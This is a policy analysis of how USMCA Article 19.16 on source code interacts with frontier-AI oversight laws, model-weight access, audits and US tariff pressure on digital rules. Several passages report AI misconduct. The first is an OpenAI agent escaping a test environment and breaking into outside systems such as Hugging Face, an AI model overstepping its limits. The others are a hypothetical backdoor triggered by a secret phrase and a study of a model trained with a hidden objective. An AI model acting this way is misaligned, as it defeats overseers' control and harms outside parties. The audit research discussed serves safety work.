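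By early December, Canadian officials hoped to reach a preliminary deal at the G20 summit. Greer had named steel, aluminium and cars as the main subjects, and had said he wanted to present proposed arrangements with Canada and Mexico to Trump before the end of the year. Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator with the United States, wants the lowest possible tariffs on the fewest possible products, and doubts that full free trade will return.

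Steve Verheul, who negotiated the USMCA for Canada, warned against this approach. Percival reports that he questioned whether Canada should make concessions before the wider USMCA negotiations, and thought that tariffs accepted now would be hard to remove later. If the tariffs remain after an interim deal, the United States can still offer to lower them when the governments turn to the digital rules in Chapter 19.

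### What Canada and Mexico want on AI and digital trade

Canada has said that the agreement may need to adapt on digital trade and AI. On 1 June 2026 it formally recommended a 16-year extension and said it would consider proposals to make North America more competitive. It has not said publicly whether it would keep, narrow or extend the source code article, so its position is compatible with both CCIA's annex and the routine audits that Canadian critics want.

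The Canadian government has been more specific about its own AI policy. From 23 July to 23 September 2026, it consulted the public on AI transparency, including how to identify AI-generated content and how to track serious incidents and AI agents. It has promised a summary of the responses but not a bill. Shared Services Canada, which runs the federal government's computer systems, has also explored a "sovereign cloud" that would keep government data in the country. The USMCA's exclusion for government procurement probably covers this plan, so Canada doesn't need to amend the agreement to carry it out. But Canada would have a reason to resist ITIF's proposal to narrow that exclusion.

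Mexico has published no comprehensive proposal for the digital trade chapter. According to ICPA, it supports an integrated digital market and defends the regulatory powers that an annex to Chapter 19 reserves for it. Mexico has been using such powers during the talks. On 14 October 2026, Sheinbaum's government issued a decree to protect children on social networks, video games and app stores. Platforms must check users' ages without relying only on what users say, give minors' accounts the most protective privacy settings, and assess risks periodically.

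The decree carries no penalties, though Sheinbaum said she would seek a law with sanctions if companies ignored it. ICPA's summary of the decree lists no duty to hand over source code. The decree addresses the concerns about children in Warren and Schakowsky's letter more closely than anything the three governments are known to have discussed under Article 19.16. Mexico was able to issue it while that article was in force.

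### The missing AI text and the 2027 review

By 18 October ICPA had found no published negotiating text on any part of digital trade. Its tracker's entry on protecting model weights records ICPA's own inference that companies or other interested groups may ask for a side letter, or a joint statement on how to interpret the article. The entry attributes the idea to no government, so its label, "Reported — not confirmed", could wrongly suggest that someone has reported a proposal.

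The interim deals that officials described in November and early December were about tariffs. So far, the only known texts that would protect model weights come from the industry.

The next formal opportunity to ask for such text is the 2027 joint review. USTR opened its consultation on 2 October 2026 and will accept written comments, and requests to speak at a public hearing, until 12 January 2027. Participants can file rebuttals for seven days after the hearing ends. The notice doesn't mention digital trade, but USTR is inviting comments on any aspect of the agreement and on what it should propose, so CCIA and Public Citizen can both repeat their requests.

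Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Charette pointed out that the Trump administration will still set trade policy, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto. But Democrats will chair the committees that Greer briefed in December 2025, and committees can issue subpoenas. Greer would therefore find it harder to ignore a committee's questions about his contacts with technology lobbyists than the same questions from Warren and Schakowsky, which he could leave unanswered in August.

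## Which AI oversight rules the source code article would touch

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). None requires developers to hand over source code or model weights before releasing a model, so Article 19.16 barely affects them. The article would conflict more directly with a Senate bill that has not passed, but only where a Canadian or Mexican company owned the code. The article probably does not protect weights, and that question matters more to a regulator that wants to inspect models closely.

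### Public reports and incident notices

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

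A developer can write all of this without showing anyone its source code. It must explain in the framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but it need not reveal the weights. It may also redact trade secrets if it justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

A company might argue that publishing a safety procedure reveals an algorithm, a term Chapter 19 defines broadly. This argument should fail because the steps managers follow to decide whether to release a model are not expressed in a program's source code.

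Incident reporting rules require developers to disclose even less. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. California requires the same information within 15 days, or a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

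New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a market-access condition, but Article 19.16 does not apply because the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, if it is closely held, its owners.

The state laws' definitions limit oversight more than the treaty does. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI might still have had to report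 the episode if the model had deceived the company in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. Legislators could drop the injury requirement without raising an issue under Article 19.16.

### Independent audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, large developers covered by Illinois's SB 315 must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency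 management agency and Attorney General.

Auditors will probably spend most of their time on documents, test records and interviews, but they may sometimes need code. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a filter blocks questions about making nerve gas, and the auditor finds that some get through. The auditor may have to read the code that connects the filter to the model to learn whether the filter is weak or was switched off for some customers. The Illinois act would then entitle the auditor to see that code.

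If a Canadian company owned that code, it would have a reasonable complaint under Article 19.16. Keeping the auditor on the premises would not resolve the complaint, because the article covers access as well as transfer. The article's permission for investigations would not resolve it either, because the code would go to a private auditor, not a regulatory body.

The complaint is weaker on the market-access condition. A developer that refuses an audit faces a civil penalty but can still offer its model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois does make deployment conditional on a disclosure statement much like New York's. The audit requirement would therefore breach the article only if a panel treated every duty on software sellers as a condition of sale.

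Few companies could raise the complaint, because the article doesn't protect American owners from an American state. Illinois's audit requirement would apply to Cohere, a leading Canadian developer, only if it crossed both the computing and revenue thresholds. A complaint is more likely to involve an American system that contains a Canadian supplier's component.

Wilson Sonsini suggests that the audit requirement may make Illinois's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than other state AI safety laws. Article 19.16 would be a poor basis for that challenge, because a successful suit would stop Illinois from applying the requirement to Canadian- or Mexican-owned code but would leave the audits of American developers in place. Illinois could also remove most of the risk by having its own agency request such code for a specific examination, with the auditor's help.

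### Federal bills on testing and access

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stronger measure in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide materials that could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a model, even as a free download, without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

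This bill combines a demand for source code with a ban on release, so it would conflict with the wording of Article 19.16 if a Canadian company owned the model. The US government could reply that the department would ask for code only to examine a particular model. But the company would point out that the program is meant to cover every model above the threshold, so it would be hard to call any one demand specific.

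The treaty's security exception would be a better defence. The program would look for ways a foreign adversary could turn a model into a weapon, and for threats to critical infrastructure. It would also look for harm to civil liberties and "healthy labor markets", which is harder to present as essential security. The government could improve its case by requesting code only for the security tests.

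The original bill's idea also appears in a much longer draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published later. The draft includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and a duty to take part in it.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July 2026, the day before Warren and Schakowsky sent their letter. Lau and colleagues cite an Axios report that the bill would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Officials can test a finished model without its source code, and developers would not have to report incidents to sell their models. Article 19.16 would matter only if the testing framework required developers to supply source code before release.

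One of two House bills from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A regulator could check this by watching a demonstration, so this basic requirement does not conflict with the source code article.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues, goes further than Illinois. It would require an annual audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether those safety measures are good enough at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control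 of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

An organisation that must judge whether safety measures are adequate may want to run its own experiments on the model, so it is more likely than an Illinois auditor to need code or weights. Its federal licence would support an argument that it reads the code on the regulator's behalf. But the article permits disclosure only "to the regulatory body", so the Commerce Department would be safer requesting the code itself. As with the other federal bills, the problem would arise only for Canadian or Mexican owners.

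### Canada's transparency consultation

The article matters more to Canada, whose rules would apply mostly to American software. The Canadian government held a consultation on AI transparency in 2026 but has not yet proposed a rule. ICPA suggests that transparency requirements could overlap with Article 19.16, but whether they do depends on how Canada drafts them.

A duty to label AI-generated images or text would not require developers to disclose any code. A duty to make AI-generated text detectable might, depending on how it is written. Some developers mark text by making a model favour certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detection program can recognise. Canada could require developers to offer a public website where anyone can check a piece of text, without requiring them to disclose how the detector works. If Canada instead made companies publish the pattern and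 the detection method before selling their models, it would probably be demanding an algorithm expressed in source code. Publication would also help people remove the marks, so Canada has a practical reason to prefer the website.

Incident reports would raise no more difficulty in Canada than in California. Canada could also require each AI agent to have an identifier that shows who operates it and a log of its actions, such as purchases or messages. Such a log would not disclose the agent's source code. Canada could therefore adopt useful rules on labels, incidents and agents while the article stays in force.

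### The EU's power to obtain code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials stronger powers than any of the American state laws, though the EU is not a party to the USMCA. Article 74 lets authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, obtain source code if they need it to check compliance and have already found that tests and documents are not enough. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

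These two powers would mostly comply with Article 19.16 if Canada copied them, because officials would use them to examine a particular system or model, which the article's second paragraph permits. A regulator can therefore have a legal right to see code, with penalties for companies that refuse, without demanding code from every seller in advance.

Another EU power would be harder for Canada to copy. Some high-risk systems need approval from a certification body before they go on sale. If other checks prove insufficient, that body may request access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters. Granting access would then be a condition of sale, and many certification bodies are private companies. A Canadian version of this rule would breach Article 19.16 if the article protects weights.

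The AI Act's limits on code access support both sides of the dispute. They suggest that strong oversight can coexist with a source code clause. But internal documents that Kristina Irion obtained show that EU trade officials sought such limits during the drafting, so a trade commitment may be one reason the Act's oversight powers are compatible with such a clause.

### Whether model weights count as source code

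A USMCA panel would start from the ordinary meaning of the article's words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Source code ordinarily means instructions that people write and can read. People do not write a model's weights, and a programmer would learn almost nothing from reading them. California and Illinois both define a weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists weights separately from underlying code. This drafting is evidence of how people use the terms, though American legislators cannot decide what a treaty with Canada and Mexico means.

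A company could reply that weights function as source code. The GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. Developers change a trained model mainly by adjusting its weights, so the weights seem to meet this definition. But the Open Source Initiative, which applied the same idea to AI in 2024, lists a system's code and its parameters as separate components.

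Weights are more like a program's machine-readable version than its source code. A computer produces that version from source code, just as it produces weights from training code and data. Article 19.16 protects the source code and does not mention what a computer makes from it. California's act refers to combining a model with "other software", which implies that a model is itself software. Even so, the article would not necessarily protect the weights, because it does not protect every part of a piece of software.

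The company has a better argument that weights are part of an algorithm. A simple program might score loan applicants by multiplying their income by one weight, multiplying their debts by another, and adding the results. Someone with an income of 50 and debts of 20, both in thousands of dollars, scores 27 if the weights are 0.7 and −0.4, but −3 if they are 0.3 and −0.9. If a programmer typed 0.7 and −0.4 into the program, those numbers would be part of the source code, and the article would protect the whole formula. The company could fairly argue that it shouldn't lose that protection by storing them in a separate file.

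The government would answer that the article covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code". When the numbers are in a separate file, the code expresses only an instruction to multiply by whatever the file contains. The company can change the numbers without changing the code. Large AI models work the same way, with billions of weights instead of two.

Model weights are almost certainly not source code, and probably not an algorithm expressed in it. The government has the better argument from the text, because the negotiators protected only source code and the algorithms in it when they could have covered trade secrets in general. The company can still argue that it would be odd to protect a model's code but not its weights if the treaty was meant to stop governments from forcing companies to give up valuable secrets.

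On this reading, Canada may require a company to deposit a model's weights, but not its source code, before sale. Officials would find the weights hard to use without also knowing how the parts of the model fit together. Instead of demanding source code, they could ask for a working copy in machine-readable form or run the model on the developer's computers.

### What a separate rule on weights would add

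The AI annex that CCIA (2025) proposed is only modest evidence that the present article leaves weights unprotected. One item asked the three governments to confirm that the core rules of the digital trade chapter apply to AI systems. CCIA would have had little need to ask for a separate promise about weights if it had been confident that those rules already cover them. But a lobby group may ask for an explicit promise just to remove doubt, and CCIA's opinion in 2025 does not show what the governments agreed in 2018.

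Of the rules discussed here, the annex's limit on demands for weights would directly affect the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and any North American copy of the EU's certification power. It would not affect California's reports or New York's incident notices. It would affect the Illinois audits only if an auditor needed to see the weights and a panel treated the audit as a condition for marketing.

CCIA's short description omits two limits in Article 19.16. First, it doesn't expressly permit investigations. A regulator could still ask for the weights of a model already on sale, but if it threatened to ban the model unless the company complied, the company could call the demand a condition for marketing. Second, the description isn't limited to weights owned by a person of another member country, so if it were read literally, the United States would be promising not to demand weights even from American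 developers. That would make Warren and Schakowsky's warning about domestic regulation much stronger than it is under the present article. American courts would still apply an act of Congress over the treaty, and negotiators might restore both limits when they wrote the full text.

It is also unclear which exceptions would apply, because the treaty's general exceptions cover particular chapters and CCIA did not say whether its annex would belong to the digital trade chapter. The security exception would be available either way.

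The annex's rule on thresholds would affect more of these laws than its rule on weights. California, New York, Illinois and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If accused of choosing an arbitrary figure, California could point out that its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. The FRONTIER Act would also have officials review its thresholds at least every two years. These reviews make the figures easier to justify, but a government would still have to defend them if another member complained.

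Canadian regulators are more likely to require safety tests than to collect weights, so the annex's mutual recognition of tests could matter more to them than the rule on weights.

### What auditors need to see

The legal dispute matters only as far as regulators need code or weights to do their work. Irion and the Alan Turing Institute's primer for trade negotiators both support access to code, but the primer accepts that officials can sometimes do without it.

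For many of the harms in Warren and Schakowsky's letter, the best evidence is what a system does, which investigators can test with invented users or job applications. Surveillance pricing is harder to test this way because a shop may base prices on years of a customer's purchases, a history investigators cannot easily fake. They would need the company's records of the prices it charged and the data it used, but not necessarily its source code.

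Tests through an interface are much worse at detecting behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only after a secret phrase of five words, each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search for prompts that set off the behaviour, though the search may fail.

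Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access of this kind in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors who can work with a model's internal calculations can attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its answers, and retrain it to see whether it has hidden abilities. The paper also recommends access to documents, training data and information about how the developer built the model, which can explain problems found in testing.

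*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this view. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their collaborators trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment does not show how much the weights helped.

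Public Citizen is right that access to weights can help auditors find security flaws and dangerous behaviour. Its claim is less convincing for discrimination in hiring or health care, which auditors can usually check more directly by comparing a system's decisions. It also describes such transparency requirements as "not hypothetical" and cites frameworks under consideration in California and New York, among other states. But the frontier AI laws those two states have enacted do not require developers to disclose weights.

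Auditors can often use weights without receiving a copy if the developer runs their experiments on its own computers. If Article 19.16 did protect weights, a government could not require even this arrangement as a condition of sale, because the article also covers access. CCIA's proposed ban on mandatory "disclosure" might still allow it, since the auditor would never see the weights. Negotiators who wanted to protect companies from theft and still allow serious audits could say so in the text.

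Training code can show what behaviour a developer rewarded, and the code that runs a product can show whether a promised filter is switched on. Auditors mostly need source code to explain a particular problem they have already found. Article 19.16 suits that kind of inquiry when a regulator conducts it, but not when the law relies on a private auditor.

### Likely results, rule by rule

The table assumes that a company from another member country owns the software, which means a Canadian or Mexican company for the American laws and bills. The last column applies CCIA's wording literally.

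| Rule | Information demanded | Likely result under Article 19.16 | Likely result under CCIA's annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public safety framework and model reports; incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to the state | No conflict | No conflict over weights; computing threshold open to challenge |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public safety framework and model reports; incident reports and a company disclosure statement to the state | No conflict | Same as California |
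| Illinois's SB 315 audits | All materials an outside auditor reasonably needs, each year from 2028 | Probably no conflict; some risk if the auditor needs source code | Some risk if the auditor needs weights; computing threshold open to challenge |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Code, training data and weights to the Energy Department on request, with no release unless the developer complies | Conflict over code, with a good security defence; probably none over weights | Conflict over both code and weights, with the same security defence; computing threshold open to challenge |
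| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Testing before deployment; voluntary incident reports | No conflict unless testing requires source code | No conflict over weights unless testing requires their disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Annual audits; assessments of the largest developers by licensed organisations | Some risk if a private auditor or assessor needs source code | Some risk if disclosure of weights becomes a condition for marketing; thresholds open to challenge |
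| Possible Canadian transparency rules | Labels, detection tools, incident reports and agent logs | No conflict unless Canada demands code or a detection algorithm before sale | No conflict over weights; Canada must accept American results for any required tests |
| EU-style powers, if Canada adopted them | Source code for specific examinations; model parameters for some approvals before sale | Code power mostly allowed; parameter power probably allowed | Code power mostly allowed; conflict if approval requires disclosure of parameters |

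## Tariff pressure and digital clauses in other trade deals

Several governments have dropped or suspended taxes on large technology companies while under American tariff pressure, and Canada said its trade talks with the United States were the reason. Laws on competition and online content have mostly survived. No government is known to have repealed or weakened an AI law because of a tariff threat. But Cambodia and Malaysia have signed agreements with the United States that probably protect model weights, which the USMCA probably leaves unprotected.

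### Warren's letter about Grok

Warren made the tariff charge most fully in a letter to Greer dated 31 March 2026, which her office released the next day. The letter concerned Grok, an AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 29 December 2025, Musk introduced a feature that let users of his social network X edit pictures with one click, and many used it to make real people in photographs appear undressed. Warren (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 4.6 million images in eleven days, 65 percent of them sexually explicit. Tens of thousands of the explicit images showed children.

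Regulators responded with existing laws. French and Indian officials announced criminal inquiries, and Ofcom, Britain's online regulator, contacted X on 5 January. By 8 January Musk had withdrawn the feature from non-paying users. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU investigated under its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and Ireland's data protection authority acted under the EU's privacy law.

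Warren argued that the Trump administration had attacked these same laws in trade talks, and that foreign governments could not have restrained Grok if the administration had succeeded. The episode is good evidence that the laws are useful. All of them were still in force when regulators needed them, so the episode does little to show that tariff pressure works.

In her most specific example, Warren writes that the administration paused negotiations with Britain in spring 2025 after reports that Britain would apply the Online Safety Act to AI image generators. The Telegraph article she cites appeared on 16 December 2025, so her date may be wrong. Britain kept the act and used it against X a few weeks after the article appeared.

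Warren also asked Greer whether the digital provisions in existing trade agreements cover AI regulation. The news site PYMNTS asked USTR about the letter but had received no answer when it published *Sen Warren Accuses White House of Using Tariffs to Help Big Tech*.

The administration says the foreign laws discriminate against American companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elizabeth Warren slams Trump for giving ‘special favors’ to Big Tech* (2026). Greer called the Digital Services Act "discriminatory and harassing" in December 2025, the month the EU fined X roughly $140 million under it. ITIF wants a tougher response, and its *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025) recommends investigating the EU's platform laws under Section 301, the American statute that allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices.

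Much of this disagreement is about size thresholds. Suppose a law covers platforms with more than 50 million users, and eight of the ten that qualify are American. The law doesn't mention nationality, but most of the cost falls on American companies. Warren considers laws like this neutral, while the administration considers them discriminatory. Judging such a law, like judging the AI thresholds that CCIA opposes, requires looking at why the legislature chose the number. A general promise not to discriminate offers little guidance on that.

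### What the reciprocal trade agreements require

By March 2026, the administration had signed reciprocal trade agreements with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia. *The New Containment Doctrine*, an analysis by Nguyen and Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found nearly identical promises in the agreements not to impose discriminatory digital services taxes or other measures that discriminate against US digital services. According to the analysis, none of the agreements was in force at that point because the countries were still completing their domestic procedures.

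The table uses the treaty text for Cambodia and Malaysia. For the other countries, it uses the frameworks they announced in 2025. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) reproduces these frameworks. They are short summaries, so any signed agreement may contain more.

| Country | Discrimination and digital services taxes | Source code | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
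| Cambodia | No "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services"; no taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact" | No forced transfer or access, except in specific investigations | Signed, not in force |
| Malaysia | Same promises, with a footnote on its right to regulate | Same ban, with six exceptions | Signed, not in force |
| Argentina | "Refraining from discrimination against U.S. digital services or digital products" | Not mentioned | Signed, not in force |
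| Guatemala | No digital services taxes "or other measures that discriminate" | Not mentioned | Signed, not in force |
| El Salvador | No "discriminatory digital services taxes" | Not mentioned | Signed, not in force |
| Indonesia | A promise to "address barriers impacting digital trade" | Not mentioned | Signed, not in force |
| Thailand | No taxes or measures that discriminate against US digital services | Not mentioned | Framework only |
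| Ecuador | No digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies | Not mentioned | Framework only |
| Switzerland and Liechtenstein | An intention to keep refraining from digital services taxes | Not mentioned | Framework only |

None of these texts has a clause on AI, but the source code clause in the Cambodian and Malaysian agreements would affect AI oversight more than Article 19.16 of the USMCA does. Neither country may make an American company transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. A developer that keeps its model weights secret could easily call them proprietary knowledge, so the clause probably covers weights even though it doesn't mention them. CCIA had to ask for a separate promise on weights in the USMCA review.

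Cambodia's exception for investigations covers only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. If an American chatbot encouraged self-harm, a Cambodian regulator could still test the chatbot and demand its source code. But the regulator could not rely on the exception to demand the model's weights, and would have to argue that the demand was not a condition of doing business.

Malaysia obtained broader exceptions. Besides investigations, they cover commercial contracts, software for critical infrastructure, legally required changes to code, government procurement, and prudential measures (normally rules to keep banks and the financial system stable). A Malaysian ministry could insist on seeing the weights of a model it was buying for its own use, because the procurement exception applies to the whole clause.

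Cambodia and Malaysia promise not to demand technology from American companies, but the United States makes no matching promise. The non-discrimination clauses also bind only the partner countries, so they do not apply to American state AI laws or the EU's platform laws, although The Next Web suggests they are broad enough to affect both. Warren and Schakowsky's concern that a trade agreement could restrict American regulators applies to the USMCA, where the duties are mutual, and not to these deals.

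The non-discrimination clauses are harder to interpret. Suppose Malaysia required safety reports from developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and nearly all of those developers were American. The United States could call this discrimination, a term the agreement does not define. Malaysia could answer that its promise on taxes covers discrimination "in law or in fact", while its promise on other measures omits those words and should therefore cover only rules that openly favour local companies. Malaysia's footnote about regulating in the public interest might also help, but it begins "for greater certainty", a phrase treaty drafters usually use to clarify a duty rather than create an exception.

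The other agreements lack the footnote, and CSIS infers from this that the United States tightened its terms after its deal with Malaysia. Malaysia may instead have bargained harder, since it also won more exceptions to the source code clause than Cambodia did.

Both countries must also consult the United States before entering any other digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". They don't have to follow American advice, but Washington would have a chance to object before they committed to, say, a European approach to AI audits.

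### The "containment doctrine" and where it has failed

Nguyen and Luck describe the deals as containment because the administration could not get the EU to repeal its Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, and then tried to stop other countries from copying the law. A small economy can accept limits on its future laws in return for lower tariffs on its exports now.

They count the signed agreements as early successes but do not identify a law that any of the six countries repealed in return. A country may give up very little by promising not to pass a law it wasn't about to pass. Indonesia made a more substantial concession. In 2018 it added software and other digital goods to its tariff book, preparing to charge customs duties on them, although it never did. According to Giardini, it has now agreed to delete those entries.

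Signing a trade deal does not always change a country's policy. Malaysia's 6 percent tax on digital services raised about $387 million in 2024. After Malaysia reached its deal with the United States, its trade ministry said it had not agreed to abolish the tax and had promised only to apply it without discriminating against American companies.

The approach has worked less well on larger economies. In September 2025 the Brazilian government sent its Congress a competition bill for "platforms with systemic relevance", most of which would be American. A US House committee objected to the bill, and USTR investigated Brazil's digital trade practices under Section 301. As of March 2026 Brazil had not withdrawn the bill.

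CSIS also notes that the agreements do not explain how the United States would enforce the clauses. By then the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, which removed the quickest threat behind the deals. The administration could still impose tariffs under other statutes, and in August 2026 it used one against Canada.

### Canada's tax, streaming payments and discoverability rules

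Canada planned a 3 percent tax on the revenue that the largest technology companies earned from Canadian users. The United States complained about it under the USMCA, but no panel ruled on the complaint.

On Friday 27 June 2025, three days before the first payment of Canada's digital services tax was due, Trump ended all trade talks with Canada over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Bloomberg's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025) reports that Canada withdrew the tax that Sunday. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) says the government did so to support the negotiations. Governments rarely state so plainly that they changed a digital policy because of trade pressure.

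In return, Canada got trade talks, which the two leaders hoped would produce a deal by 21 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US* (2025). The two countries had not reached a comprehensive deal by early December 2026. Canada still completed the repeal, which became law on 26 March 2026, according to ICPA.

The cause of Canada's retreat on streaming is less certain. In May 2026 the Canadian broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, tripled the share of Canadian revenue that large streaming services must spend on Canadian content, to 15 percent. The US ambassador called on Canada to rescind the policy, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the streaming companies, asked the cabinet to reconsider. On 3 June the government announced that it had told the CRTC to back down and would put C$600 million of public money into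 the industry. Carney said he wanted to keep costs down for Canadians. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said American objections were not the only reason, implying that they were one (ABC News' *Canadian government tells regulator to back off charging streamers like Netflix more* (2026)).

The government has since said it will end the payments altogether. It had not formally started that process by 21 September, according to the Canadian Press report *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax* (2026). Legree (2026), in *‘Nothing further to report’*, found that the government still intended to end them, even though the trade talks had collapsed in August.

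An opposition leader asked Carney in Parliament whether he would reconsider both decisions, since they had failed to secure progress with the United States. Carney replied, "No." If he had made the concessions only to get a deal, this was a natural time to withdraw them. He may have wanted to keep new talks possible, or come to prefer the new policy for its own sake.

Carney did refuse one American demand, on "discoverability". Karadeglija (2026) explains in *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes* that Canadian law requires streaming services to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. The United States was objecting before the CRTC had written the detailed rules. The CRTC had said in May that it would work with each platform individually before imposing anything on the whole industry.

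Greer disputed Carney's claim that this demand helped to end the talks. He called the dispute over French a "funny fake story" and said the problem was the streaming payments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian culture, French are fundamental rights*). His account is hard to accept because Canada had already announced that it would drop those payments, although it had not formally done so. Canada's ambassador in Washington also confirmed that the two sides had argued about French-language content on American streaming services. Within days of the breakdown, the CRTC said it would go ahead with its rules.

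Greer had also objected to a Quebec law, Bill 109, that would let the province set a minimum proportion of French-language content. Quebec adopted it in December 2025, but it cannot take effect until the province writes regulations. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*, considers the law unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter, and expects the Canadian government to support a court challenge. If a court strikes the law down for that reason, the outcome would not be a success for tariff pressure.

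The talks also broke down over vehicle tariffs and Canada's freedom to make other trade deals, so the refusal on discoverability does not by itself explain the 50 percent tariffs that followed.

Canada's concessions have not ended the demands. In November 2026, an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple asked US negotiators to act against Canada's discoverability rules, copyright protections, and streaming and online news laws, according to *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026). Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief negotiator, expects the United States to keep raising such issues. In *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026), he says Canada's cultural exemption offers limited protection because the Americans may retaliate whenever Canada uses it. He also thinks it is hard to write a rule for large digital companies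 that Washington will not call discriminatory, because so many of them are American.

In late November, Greer listed the remaining obstacles to a Canadian deal without naming culture or digital rules, though he ended the list with "et cetera" (Caruso-Moro (2026), in *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative*).

### What the EU, Britain and South Korea gave up

The EU conceded little on digital rules in its August 2025 framework with the United States. It agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The EU had considered such fees several times but never adopted them, so the commitment ruled out a possible policy without changing existing law. The European Commission said that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital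 Services Act were not part of the negotiations.

The administration kept pressing the EU after the deal. Around the turn of 2026, it imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans involved in drafting the two acts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already suggested that the EU could get a better deal on steel and aluminium if it rolled back its digital rules. In March 2026, CSIS saw no sign that the EU was retreating from the laws, but their enforcement may have been more vulnerable. Giardini cites reports that the EU delayed fines on Google, Apple and Meta because of trade tensions. The EU eventually imposed the fines, including €2.95 billion on Google.

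Britain's 2025 trade deal with the United States left its digital services tax unchanged. Britain promised only to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions" later. In a separate technology memorandum, both countries said they intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", but the memorandum does not require Britain to change any law.

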